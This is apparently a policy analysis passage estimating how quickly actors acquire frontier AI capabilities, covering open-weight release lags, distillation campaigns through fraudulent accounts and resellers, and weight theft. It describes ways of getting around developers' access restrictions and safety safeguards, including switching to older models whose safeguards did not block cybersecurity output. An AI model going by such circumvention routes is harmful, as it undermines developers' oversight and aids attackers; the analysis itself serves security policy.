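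Money could partly make up for a lack of skill. With about $2 million for compute, a developer would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven AI laboratories. With about $10 million, it could have made more mistakes, and a team of four with a combined two years of relevant experience would have been enough.

DeepMind and Google already had the money, chips and engineers but, according to the case studies, had not appreciated how useful a model like GPT-3 would be. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up its imitators. An announcement can therefore help the richest rivals build a comparable model sooner, even if the developer releases nothing else.

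This history may understate how hard it is to copy a model today. Developers had published most of what GPT-3's imitators needed to know about data and algorithms, so neither was a serious obstacle. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

More recent evidence concerns well-funded companies that still have far less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI asks whether such companies can make up a tenfold gap by using compute more efficiently, and stresses that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the companies that spend less more than it helps the leaders.

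Developing better algorithms probably doesn't make up for having less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek has produced notable algorithms, and scarcity gives a developer a reason to take risks on unusual methods. But testing new ideas also takes a lot of compute. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for differences in prices.

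Copying the leaders' ideas helps more. After OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, several competitors produced their own within months. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. But the leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models, and a follower that learned everything on release day would still need perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them most of the research.

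Epoch AI considers distilling the leaders' models the most useful of the three methods, but expects all three together not to close a tenfold gap.

However, a follower can remain a steady distance behind the leader. Suppose both increase their spending 3.8-fold a year, while the cost of training a given model falls 3.9-fold a year. The follower's budget then grows about 15-fold a year relative to that cost. It makes up a tenfold shortfall in ln(10)/ln(15) years, or about ten months, but by then the leader has advanced another ten months. This fits Epoch AI's tentative view that capabilities have stayed a similar distance apart because the gap in compute has not changed much.

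### Chips, people and data

The crossing formula assumes that money can buy whatever the actor needs. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, whose own chip industry is behind. An actor that can't replace its chips benefits only from better algorithms. If these improve threefold a year, the illustrative wait rises from 2.2 to 2.7 years. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, but Epoch AI thinks the gap with American companies is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It is less certain about what happens after that.

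Skilled people are also harder to obtain than the formula implies. The leading companies can supplement their researchers with their best models, including models that nobody outside the company can use. Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter more within a few years, and it could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Data has become a larger expense. Rethink Priorities estimated that producing GPT-3's unprocessed training data cost only about $660,000. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data and simulated training tasks, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. If so, a newcomer can't get all the savings in the table from published papers. It also has to buy or make comparable data, and C should include that cost along with the cost of chips.

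## Waiting for a foreign or competing developer to release one

Waiting for another developer's model requires nothing of an actor until the release, while building one requires money, chips and engineers from the start. The actor can't bring the release forward, and better security at the original developer doesn't delay it, because the timing depends on when a rival reaches the capability and chooses to release the model. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

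### Reaching the capability, then releasing it

The rival takes these two steps in succession, so their times add. Moonshot AI has kept the second step short. It published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after it opened hosted access in July 2026, and it did much the same with a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that autumn. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, dates the successor's announcement to October 24. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised the weights by November 4, and it released them that day, eleven days after the announcement.

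Some developers never publish their models' weights. Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September, as available only through hosted access. Suppose rivals reach a capability at a combined rate of 2 a year, and each has a 50% chance of publishing its weights straight away and otherwise never does (both numbers are illustrative). Open-weight equivalents then arrive at a rate of 1 a year, so the average wait for weights is a year instead of six months. If all the rivals sell hosted access, an actor willing to use a foreign service still waits only six months on average.

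Outsiders usually see a model only when its developer releases it. The published lags therefore cover both steps together.

### How far behind open-weight models are

To measure a lag, evaluators take a new model, find the earliest leading model that performed about as well, and count the time between the two release dates.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, based on both narrow tasks and simulated networks. Its internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI has not published those earlier results model by model, which makes the narrowing hard to check. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated their capabilities.

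AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. It partly answered that question in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the open-weight model was about five months behind. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

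Epoch AI compares countries instead of release methods, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The data includes models released as late as December 2025, so the average appears to predate Kimi K3. The average also covers closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max, which an actor can't download.

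The most recent general count, from December 3, 2026, is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale designed for comparisons over time.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
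| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

These five lags average 107 days, or three and a half months, and show no clear trend. Ergo was the best American open-weight model at the time but not the best overall, so it is weak evidence of how long an actor willing to accept a model from any country must wait.

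### Why the figures disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. A single model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, has four different lags:

| Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report | about 2 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI's main simulated network | more than 7 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |

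CAISI produced both the first and the last of these estimates. Its method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has a capability θi and each task j a difficulty δj, and the chance that the model succeeds is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θi − δj)))

In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the tests before seeing the results.

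Easy or familiar tests make a lag look shorter. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, too close to tell them apart. PortBench, which tests whether models can rewrite programs in another language, is private, so developers can't tune their models to it. On that test, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The assessment put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but four months behind on cyber.

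The lag for Kimi K3 depends even more on the intended use. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, so it had no lag for that use. It is 95 days behind on Raschka's general index. A week after the launch, CAISI and AISI found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

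Matching one model to another is also imprecise because closed models appear at irregular intervals. AISI considered DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, used the same results to place it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which is over three months older than Opus 4.5.

All these counts start when the leading model becomes available to outside users or testers. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling access, its real lead is three months longer than the chart shows, unless its rivals also hold models back, as DeepMind did with Gopher. For a developer deciding whether to withhold a finished model, the relevant lead is measured from the day the model was finished.

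### A lag is shorter than a wait

An actor that wants an equivalent of a particular closed model usually waits longer than the published lag. That lag is the time between the release of a new open-weight model and the earlier release of the most advanced closed model it matches. The new model is also the first open-weight equivalent of some somewhat older closed models, and the wait for an equivalent of those was longer.

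Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Kimi K3 did not match it on Raschka's index, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did on November 4. The published lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is 64 days because it is counted from the release of the newer Fable 5.1, which the model also matched. Someone who had wanted an open-weight equivalent of Fable 5 since June had waited 148 days.

If leading open-weight models appear every k months, each of them L months behind the closed frontier when it appears, and the frontier improves steadily, then

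shortest wait = L

longest wait = L + k

average wait = L + k/2

Kimi K3 matched the public frontier of late April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the frontier of September 1. If no other open-weight model filled the gap, capabilities that first became public between those dates took 64 to 195 days to appear in an open-weight model. The average was about 130 days, twice the published lag.

Actors without access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted on April 7, waited even longer for an equivalent. AISI describes Mythos 5 as representing the frontier of closed models in June, so it was presumably at least as capable as the preview. If so, these actors waited about seven months for an open-weight model that could attack simulated networks as well as the preview could.

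### From a wait to a rate

A constant release rate, calculated by dividing one by the average wait, assigns sizable probabilities to waits shorter or longer than those observed. A six-month average implies a rate of 2 a year and a 39% chance of a release within three months, but none of AISI's lags was that short. Epoch AI's seven-month average gives a 44% chance of a match within four months, although the gap has never been smaller than that. It also gives a 14% chance of a wait longer than 14 months, the largest gap in three years.

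A rival that starts out several months behind can't catch up on the first day. The simplest correction is a *delayed rate*, which is zero for the first d months and constant afterwards. If m is the average wait in months, then for any t greater than d

chance of a release within t months = 1 − e^(−(t − d)/(m − d))

If the average wait is six months and the delay is four, the rate is zero for the first four months and then 6 a year. A *rising rate* avoids this sudden jump. The table compares these two with a constant rate. All three have an average wait of six months, and for the rising rate, the wait follows a Weibull distribution with a shape of 3. The numbers are illustrative.

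| Chance of a release within | Constant rate | Delayed rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 0% | 9% |
| 6 months | 63% | 63% | 51% |
| 9 months | 78% | 92% | 91% |
| 12 months | 86% | 98% | over 99% |

The rising rate is probably the safest of the three for general capabilities, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag shows that a match within three months is possible. The delayed rate fits cyber capabilities better, because the shortest measured lag there is about four months.

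The choice also changes the combined rate. Earlier tables gave foreign and competing releases an illustrative rate of 0.35 a year, which means an average wait of almost three years. The measured lags suggest something closer to 2 a year wherever benchmark scores are a good guide to usefulness. Suppose that this route takes six months on average and the other five keep their illustrative total of 0.60 a year:

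| | Constant rate for releases | Delayed rate for releases |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait by any route | 4.6 months | 5.1 months |
| Chance that a release comes first | 77% | 74% |
| Chance of acquisition within 3 months | 48% | 14% |

The average wait changes by only two weeks, but the chance of acquisition within three months falls by more than two thirds. A developer that withholds a model briefly so defenders can prepare should care mostly about the last row.

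Commey does not use AISI's figures to set the rate for adversaries, because a gap between release dates does not measure how long a particular actor needs to obtain a working substitute.

### From published weights to a working model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, the weights alone would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, which leaves room for long inputs and many simultaneous users. By contrast, Commey notes that the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. DeepSeek published six smaller models alongside R1, which helped actors with modest hardware, though a smaller model may not be an adequate substitute.

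An actor without its own hardware can rent it. For its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers. Moonshot has also made installation easier. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company published some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently and manage large numbers of AI agents. A well-equipped laboratory may therefore be able to use a model within days of its publication. A small organisation has to find the money and staff first, or wait for another company to host the model.

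Once the model is running, using it costs little. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These amounts exclude the costs of staff and of finding a way into a real network.

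### If the leading developers stop publishing

A few Chinese companies account for most of this route's speed, and their government could stop them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a turn towards closed models ever since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, yet the open releases have continued. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for open source and sharing, but also for security and control. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. In October the government proposed new export controls on AI. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply, not that it is doing so now.

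DeepSeek and MiniMax are delaying the release of their most advanced weights, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. MiniMax also removed some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model, which had found serious software flaws and broken published cryptographic schemes in the company's tests. It plans to offer those capabilities separately to a few Chinese research institutions. Anyone else who wants them has to wait for a different developer to release them.

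Removing a capability may not make a model inadequate for an attacker. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. AISI still found that the model was comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks and didn't refuse any of the tasks.

Fees could also slow this route. Goldman Sachs predicts that Chinese developers might charge cloud companies to host their models (Dina 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). This would presumably affect small users that rent access the most and actors with their own chips the least.

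A delay in publishing a model makes everyone wait that much longer for its weights. With the delayed rate above, a three-month pause between finishing a model and publishing it would move the earliest release from four months to seven and reduce the chance of a release within six months from 63% to zero. The pause would not set back actors that could use the developer's hosted service in the meantime.

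If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights entirely, the effect would depend on who else publishes. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Without Chinese models, the best available weights would therefore have been about three months further behind. People would keep the weights they had already downloaded, so a stop would affect only actors that need something better than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

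Developers may also never publish an equivalent. The average wait is then undefined, but the chance of a release by a given date can still be calculated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no equivalent ever appears, and that otherwise the delayed rate applies (again illustrative). The chance of a release within a year is then 79% instead of 98%. If a year passes without one, the chance that none is coming rises from 20% to 93%. Without a release, the rate for this route would be zero for four months, jump to 4.8 a year, and fall to about 0.4 by the end of the year, because the continued lack of a release would be evidence that developers had stopped publishing.

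## Distilling a model and buying access through intermediaries

Most of the leading open-weight models come from the Chinese developers that American companies accuse of distilling their models. Distilling a model and buying access from a reseller both start with someone outside the developer sending requests to a hosted model and collecting the answers. That is enough for a buyer who only needs the answers, but one who wants a copy of the model still has to train it, which is most of the work.

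### What a student learns from a teacher

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model by having it imitate good solutions (*supervised fine-tuning*) and by rewarding it for solving problems with checkable answers (*reinforcement learning*). CNAS describes four ways a stronger model can help train a weaker one, called the student. The stronger model can write new training material, supply worked reasoning for the student to imitate, remove errors from existing data, and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

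Imitation is the simplest of these. The student's developer sends the teacher a large set of problems, stores the answers and trains the student to reproduce them. The student learns the teacher's behaviour on those problems and whatever it can generalise from them.

Distilled data is useful only if the developer has its own pre-trained base model, chips, suitable problems and people who know how to run post-training. Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *How distillation is used today* that a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts and that good prompts are often the hardest part to get. He adds that a model then needs a great deal of filtering and reinforcement learning to approach the level of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Beren (2026), drawing on experience at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that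 distilled data mostly gives a model its start, and that the large gains come later, when the model learns from its own attempts.

CNAS thinks distillation also matters during reinforcement learning, because a strong model can grade attempts that a weak one would misjudge. Lambert doubts that this helps much, and thinks the best models cost too much to use as graders. If Lambert is right, distillation matters less as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

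The size of the student also limits the copy. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model, and Epoch AI compares their scores:

| Model | Weights active at a time | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Mid-sized student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
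| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion student keeps 95% of the teacher's score in mathematics but only 69% in science, where success depends more on knowing facts. The smallest student scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-choice questions. Part of each score comes from the Qwen base model, so the table doesn't show how much the students learned from R1.

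### How much capability transfers

Researchers isolate the teacher's contribution by training the same student model with and without the teacher's outputs. *The Distillation Game* (2026) did this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student and three commercial models as teachers. One version of the student learned from questions and answers alone, and the others also learned from a teacher's written reasoning.

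| What the student trained on | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on the teachers' reasoning raised the score on the school problems by about 50 points. On the harder set, it added between one and five points beyond training on the answers alone. Much of the larger gain may come from the student learning to write out its working. This can help a small model with easy arithmetic, but it doesn't teach the model mathematics it lacks.

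Because reasoning is useful to a student, developers of closed models often hide it. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of such defences on three benchmarks, with a 14-billion-weight Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-weight Qwen student. Removing the reasoning cut the student's mathematics score to 46% of its undefended level. In the other 26 combinations of defence and benchmark, the student scored between 93% and 103% of its undefended level. The teacher and student came from the same family, and the trainer did not try to get around the defences, so results could differ with another pair of models or a more determined trainer.

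Software agents are closer to what a frontier developer sells. *SWE-OPD* (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model score a 9-billion-parameter one's attempts at about 5,000 coding tasks. The student's success rate then rose by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points on three tests of real software repairs. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) used far more material, over 200,000 records of two teachers at work, and its best results were 61.7% on one of those tests and 36.8% on the hardest. Those scores show how well a model trained this way can perform, but measuring how much the teachers contributed would take a comparison with the same students before training.

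Which capabilities transfer also depends on the teacher the developer picks. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), student models with under a billion weights learned to summarise and label articles. The student of a reasoning model scored 76.2 on the accuracy and substance of its summaries, against 57.0 for the student of an ordinary model of the same size. But a third student, taught by a larger model with extra synthetic examples, was the best at labelling. Lambert reports that at larger scale, too, the best teacher is often not the strongest model and may be an open one. Cutting off access to the newest closed model might therefore hinder a distiller less than that model's benchmark lead implies.

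From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

A distilled model can overtake its teacher on some tasks because its developer keeps training it. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), distilled copies don't reach the originals' full capabilities. Lebovic replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always the case, and gave GLM 5.1's cybersecurity skills as a counterexample.

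### The documented campaigns

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

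Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gave much larger numbers and named more companies:

| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none listed | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
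| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | none listed | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none listed | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude. All these campaigns targeted publicly available models. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use.

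In a joint warning the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

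Some details in the warning are hard to reconcile with release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out seven months before GPT-5. It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 is unlikely to have had any effect, since Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's release.

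*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts. The total combines Anthropic's June figure for Alibaba (28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5) with the February figures. The Alibaba period overlaps with the period covered by the September disclosure of 151 million exchanges, so adding that figure to SCSP's total would count some exchanges twice. SCSP describes all the numbers as a provider's allegations.

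Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. These projects were small and published openly. They show how common the method is, but they are not evidence of the covert campaigns that Anthropic describes.

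### Replies from China

Chinese regulators discussed the accusations with American officials in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese government documents encourage companies to distil models but don't tell them to use American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations rejected the American view that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed.

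A memo from Fudan University (2026) interprets the controversy as part of an American effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its research. SCSP reports that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about supplying chips.

Both sides agree that distillation is widespread and has legitimate uses. They disagree about whether the access was authorised and how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models.

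### What the counts measure

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a developer gained. Alibaba presumably used some of the 151 million exchanges attributed to it to build software for its own research, because Anthropic describes that use alongside distillation. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training.

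The counts also depend on detection. DeepSeek's total was 150,000 in February and 12.1 million over two weeks in July, about 80 times as many. The increase could reflect a much larger campaign, better detection, or both.

The volume of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the companies benefited. CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 took about 4 billion. The three companies together therefore had roughly 40 to 100 times as much as one successful distillation required, and their models almost certainly learned less from the last billion tokens than from the first. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, its small share would have been between a third and nearly all of what one such run needs.

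Measuring the gain directly would mean training the same model twice, changing only whether the distilled data is included. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the developer's base model nor its data, and that a full-sized experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic reports significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but gives no figures. The US agencies describe development times as "significantly shorter" but don't say by how much.

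### Using a model without copying it

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so buyers there go through intermediaries. CNAS distinguishes several kinds. Resellers, which Chinese users call transfer stations, sell access through accounts they control. Routing services give application developers one connection to many companies' models, and may hide the final user without intending to. Front companies hide the final user deliberately. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of setting up a reseller that has no visible link to MiniMax, offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and collects the conversations that pass through it.

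Reselling access to models is a mature business with ordinary customers, many of whom only want help with coding or translation. CNAS found that the largest reseller of Claude access had made over 50,000 sales. Another reseller lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal operating expenses.

Some people use a restricted model without knowing it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' output. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. A benchmark run through such a service could measure Claude instead of the advertised model, which is a good reason to prefer tests on downloaded weights, such as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2.

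Resold access is quick and needs no chips or engineers, but the developer can still read the requests. Anthropic learned from forwarded traffic about Chinese surveillance footage of one person and about working passwords for a Russian government database. Resold access to a model might therefore be inadequate for an intelligence agency that wants to keep its targets secret, even if it suits a translator perfectly.

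A model's safeguards still apply to actors who distill it or buy access through intermediaries. Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable 5, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Since Zhipu could still find a usable alternative, how much a developer's safeguards delay an actor depends partly on the developer's competitors.

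Access can also end at any time. Suppose that an account lasts three weeks on average before the developer closes it, and that the chance of closure is the same every day (both illustrative). The chance that it survives a job lasting d days is then

e^(−d/21)

which is 95% for one day, 72% for a week and about 1% for 90 days. A buyer who can find a replacement in two days would still have access 91% of the time. Interruptions like these hardly matter to someone writing software, who can pause and resume. They matter much more to an attacker halfway through a break-in.

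In two of Anthropic's cases, temporary access was enough for the actors' purposes. Criminals stole a company's access key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A Chinese app studio that bought access through resellers ran thousands of artificial dating profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

### Where the two routes belong in the sum

The rate for intermediaries depends almost entirely on how the developer offers the model. If the model is on general sale and a refused buyer needs a week on average to find a reseller, the rate is 52 a year. The other five routes add only an illustrative 0.90 a year, which barely changes the average wait of about seven days. If only the developer's own staff can use the model, the rate for intermediaries is zero. The illustrative 0.05 a year in earlier tables suits a gated preview, where outsiders have access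 but few of them would pass it on.

A single sum therefore hides a large difference between using a model and having a copy of it. It is better to calculate two rates, one for first *use*, which includes intermediaries, and one for getting a *lasting copy*, which excludes them. For the illustrative actor, the second rate is 0.90 a year, which means an average wait of 1.11 years. In the model that Commey uses, an actor never loses access after acquiring it. That assumption fits downloaded weights well but fits a reseller's account badly.

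An actor that copies a model by distillation first buys access to it, then collects its outputs, trains the student on them and tests the result. These steps happen in sequence, so their times add. If access takes one week, collection four weeks, and training and testing eight (again illustrative), the whole route takes 13 weeks. Delaying access by a week adds only a week to that total, but blocking access entirely closes the route unless the actor can use another model as the teacher.

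Distillation itself fits the sum less easily. For a company that builds its own models, it mostly makes a project cheaper or faster that the company would have pursued anyway. The crossing formula given earlier for independent development can take account of this. If distillation cuts the necessary compute by a factor s, while the cost of a given model falls by a factor r a year, the company can afford the model sooner by

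ln(s)/ln(r) years

If distillation cuts costs threefold and costs also fall threefold a year, distillation shortens the wait by exactly one year. The actor with $50 million and a $1 billion target would wait 1.7 years instead of 2.7. This only applies if a suitable teacher model is already available. While a developer withholds its best model, a distiller has to use an older or weaker one.

An analyst can count distillation twice by estimating the rate of independent development from companies that already distil. Suppose that development has a rate of 0.30 a year without distillation and 0.45 with it. Separate entries of 0.30 for development and 0.15 for distillation give the right total. But if the analyst measures 0.45 for development and adds another 0.15 for distillation, the combined rate across all routes rises from 0.95 to 1.10, and the chance of acquisition within a year rises from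 61% to 67%, although nothing about the actor has changed.

Foreign releases can also lead to counting distillation twice. If the US agencies are right, the lags of Chinese open-weight models already include whatever time distillation saved. A hospital that waits for Kimi's weights does no distilling of its own, so a rate based on those lags needs no separate addition for distillation.

Listing distillation and independent development separately can understate the delay from closing a route, even when the combined rate is right. In the earlier calculation, ending independent development lowered the combined rate by 0.30 and added 5.8 months to the average wait. But if distillation only works as an aid to development, ending development ends both. The combined rate then falls by 0.45, to 0.50, and the average wait rises by 11.4 months, to two years. Ending distillation alone still adds 2.4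 months.

Distillation should have its own rate when the actor starts from someone else's open-weight model and needs only a narrow skill. For example, the trainers of the Qwen models distilled from R1 didn't have to pre-train anything, and those models could do mathematics nearly as well as R1. An actor with a few chips and some experience might succeed at something similar long before it could build a general model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also predicts that distillation will help most when a laboratory has no training programme of its own for a capability and can use the leader's model to get started.

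### What data would give a rate

The most useful data on intermediaries would record, for each actor a developer had refused, when it began looking for access, when it first succeeded, how long the access lasted and whether it was enough for the actor's purpose. Developers already have some of this data, because they know when an account opened and when they closed it. But their records omit buyers who looked and failed, so a rate estimated from those records alone would be too high.

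To measure how long distillation takes, one needs to know when the campaign began and when the student model first passed a test of the relevant capability, preferably a private test. Anthropic came close to this with MiniMax, because it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and could follow the process from data collection to launch. However, it published the number of exchanges but not how long that process took.

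With a constant rate, the estimate from such records is

rate = number of successes / total time that all the actors spent trying

where the total includes the time of those that had not succeeded when the record ended. If eight developers spent six years between them and four succeeded, the rate would be 0.67 a year (illustrative). With only four successes, its standard error would be about half of that. The result would describe distillation and development together. Separating them would require similar developers that did not distil, or small training runs with and without a teacher's data at several sizes.

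The absence of known attempts on Mythos Preview is so far only weak evidence that such attempts are rare. Anthropic's September disclosure covers less than five months after the preview's launch. If resellers and distillers together averaged two attempts a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would still be about 45%.

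## Stealing weights or receiving leaked ones

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. Even if it does, neither the thief nor the developer has much reason to disclose the theft. Dividing the number of known thefts by the time developers have been at risk could therefore greatly underestimate the rate. Analysts can instead multiply how often attackers try by the share of attempts that succeed, or estimate the highest rate consistent with the number of known thefts.

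### Attempts and successes

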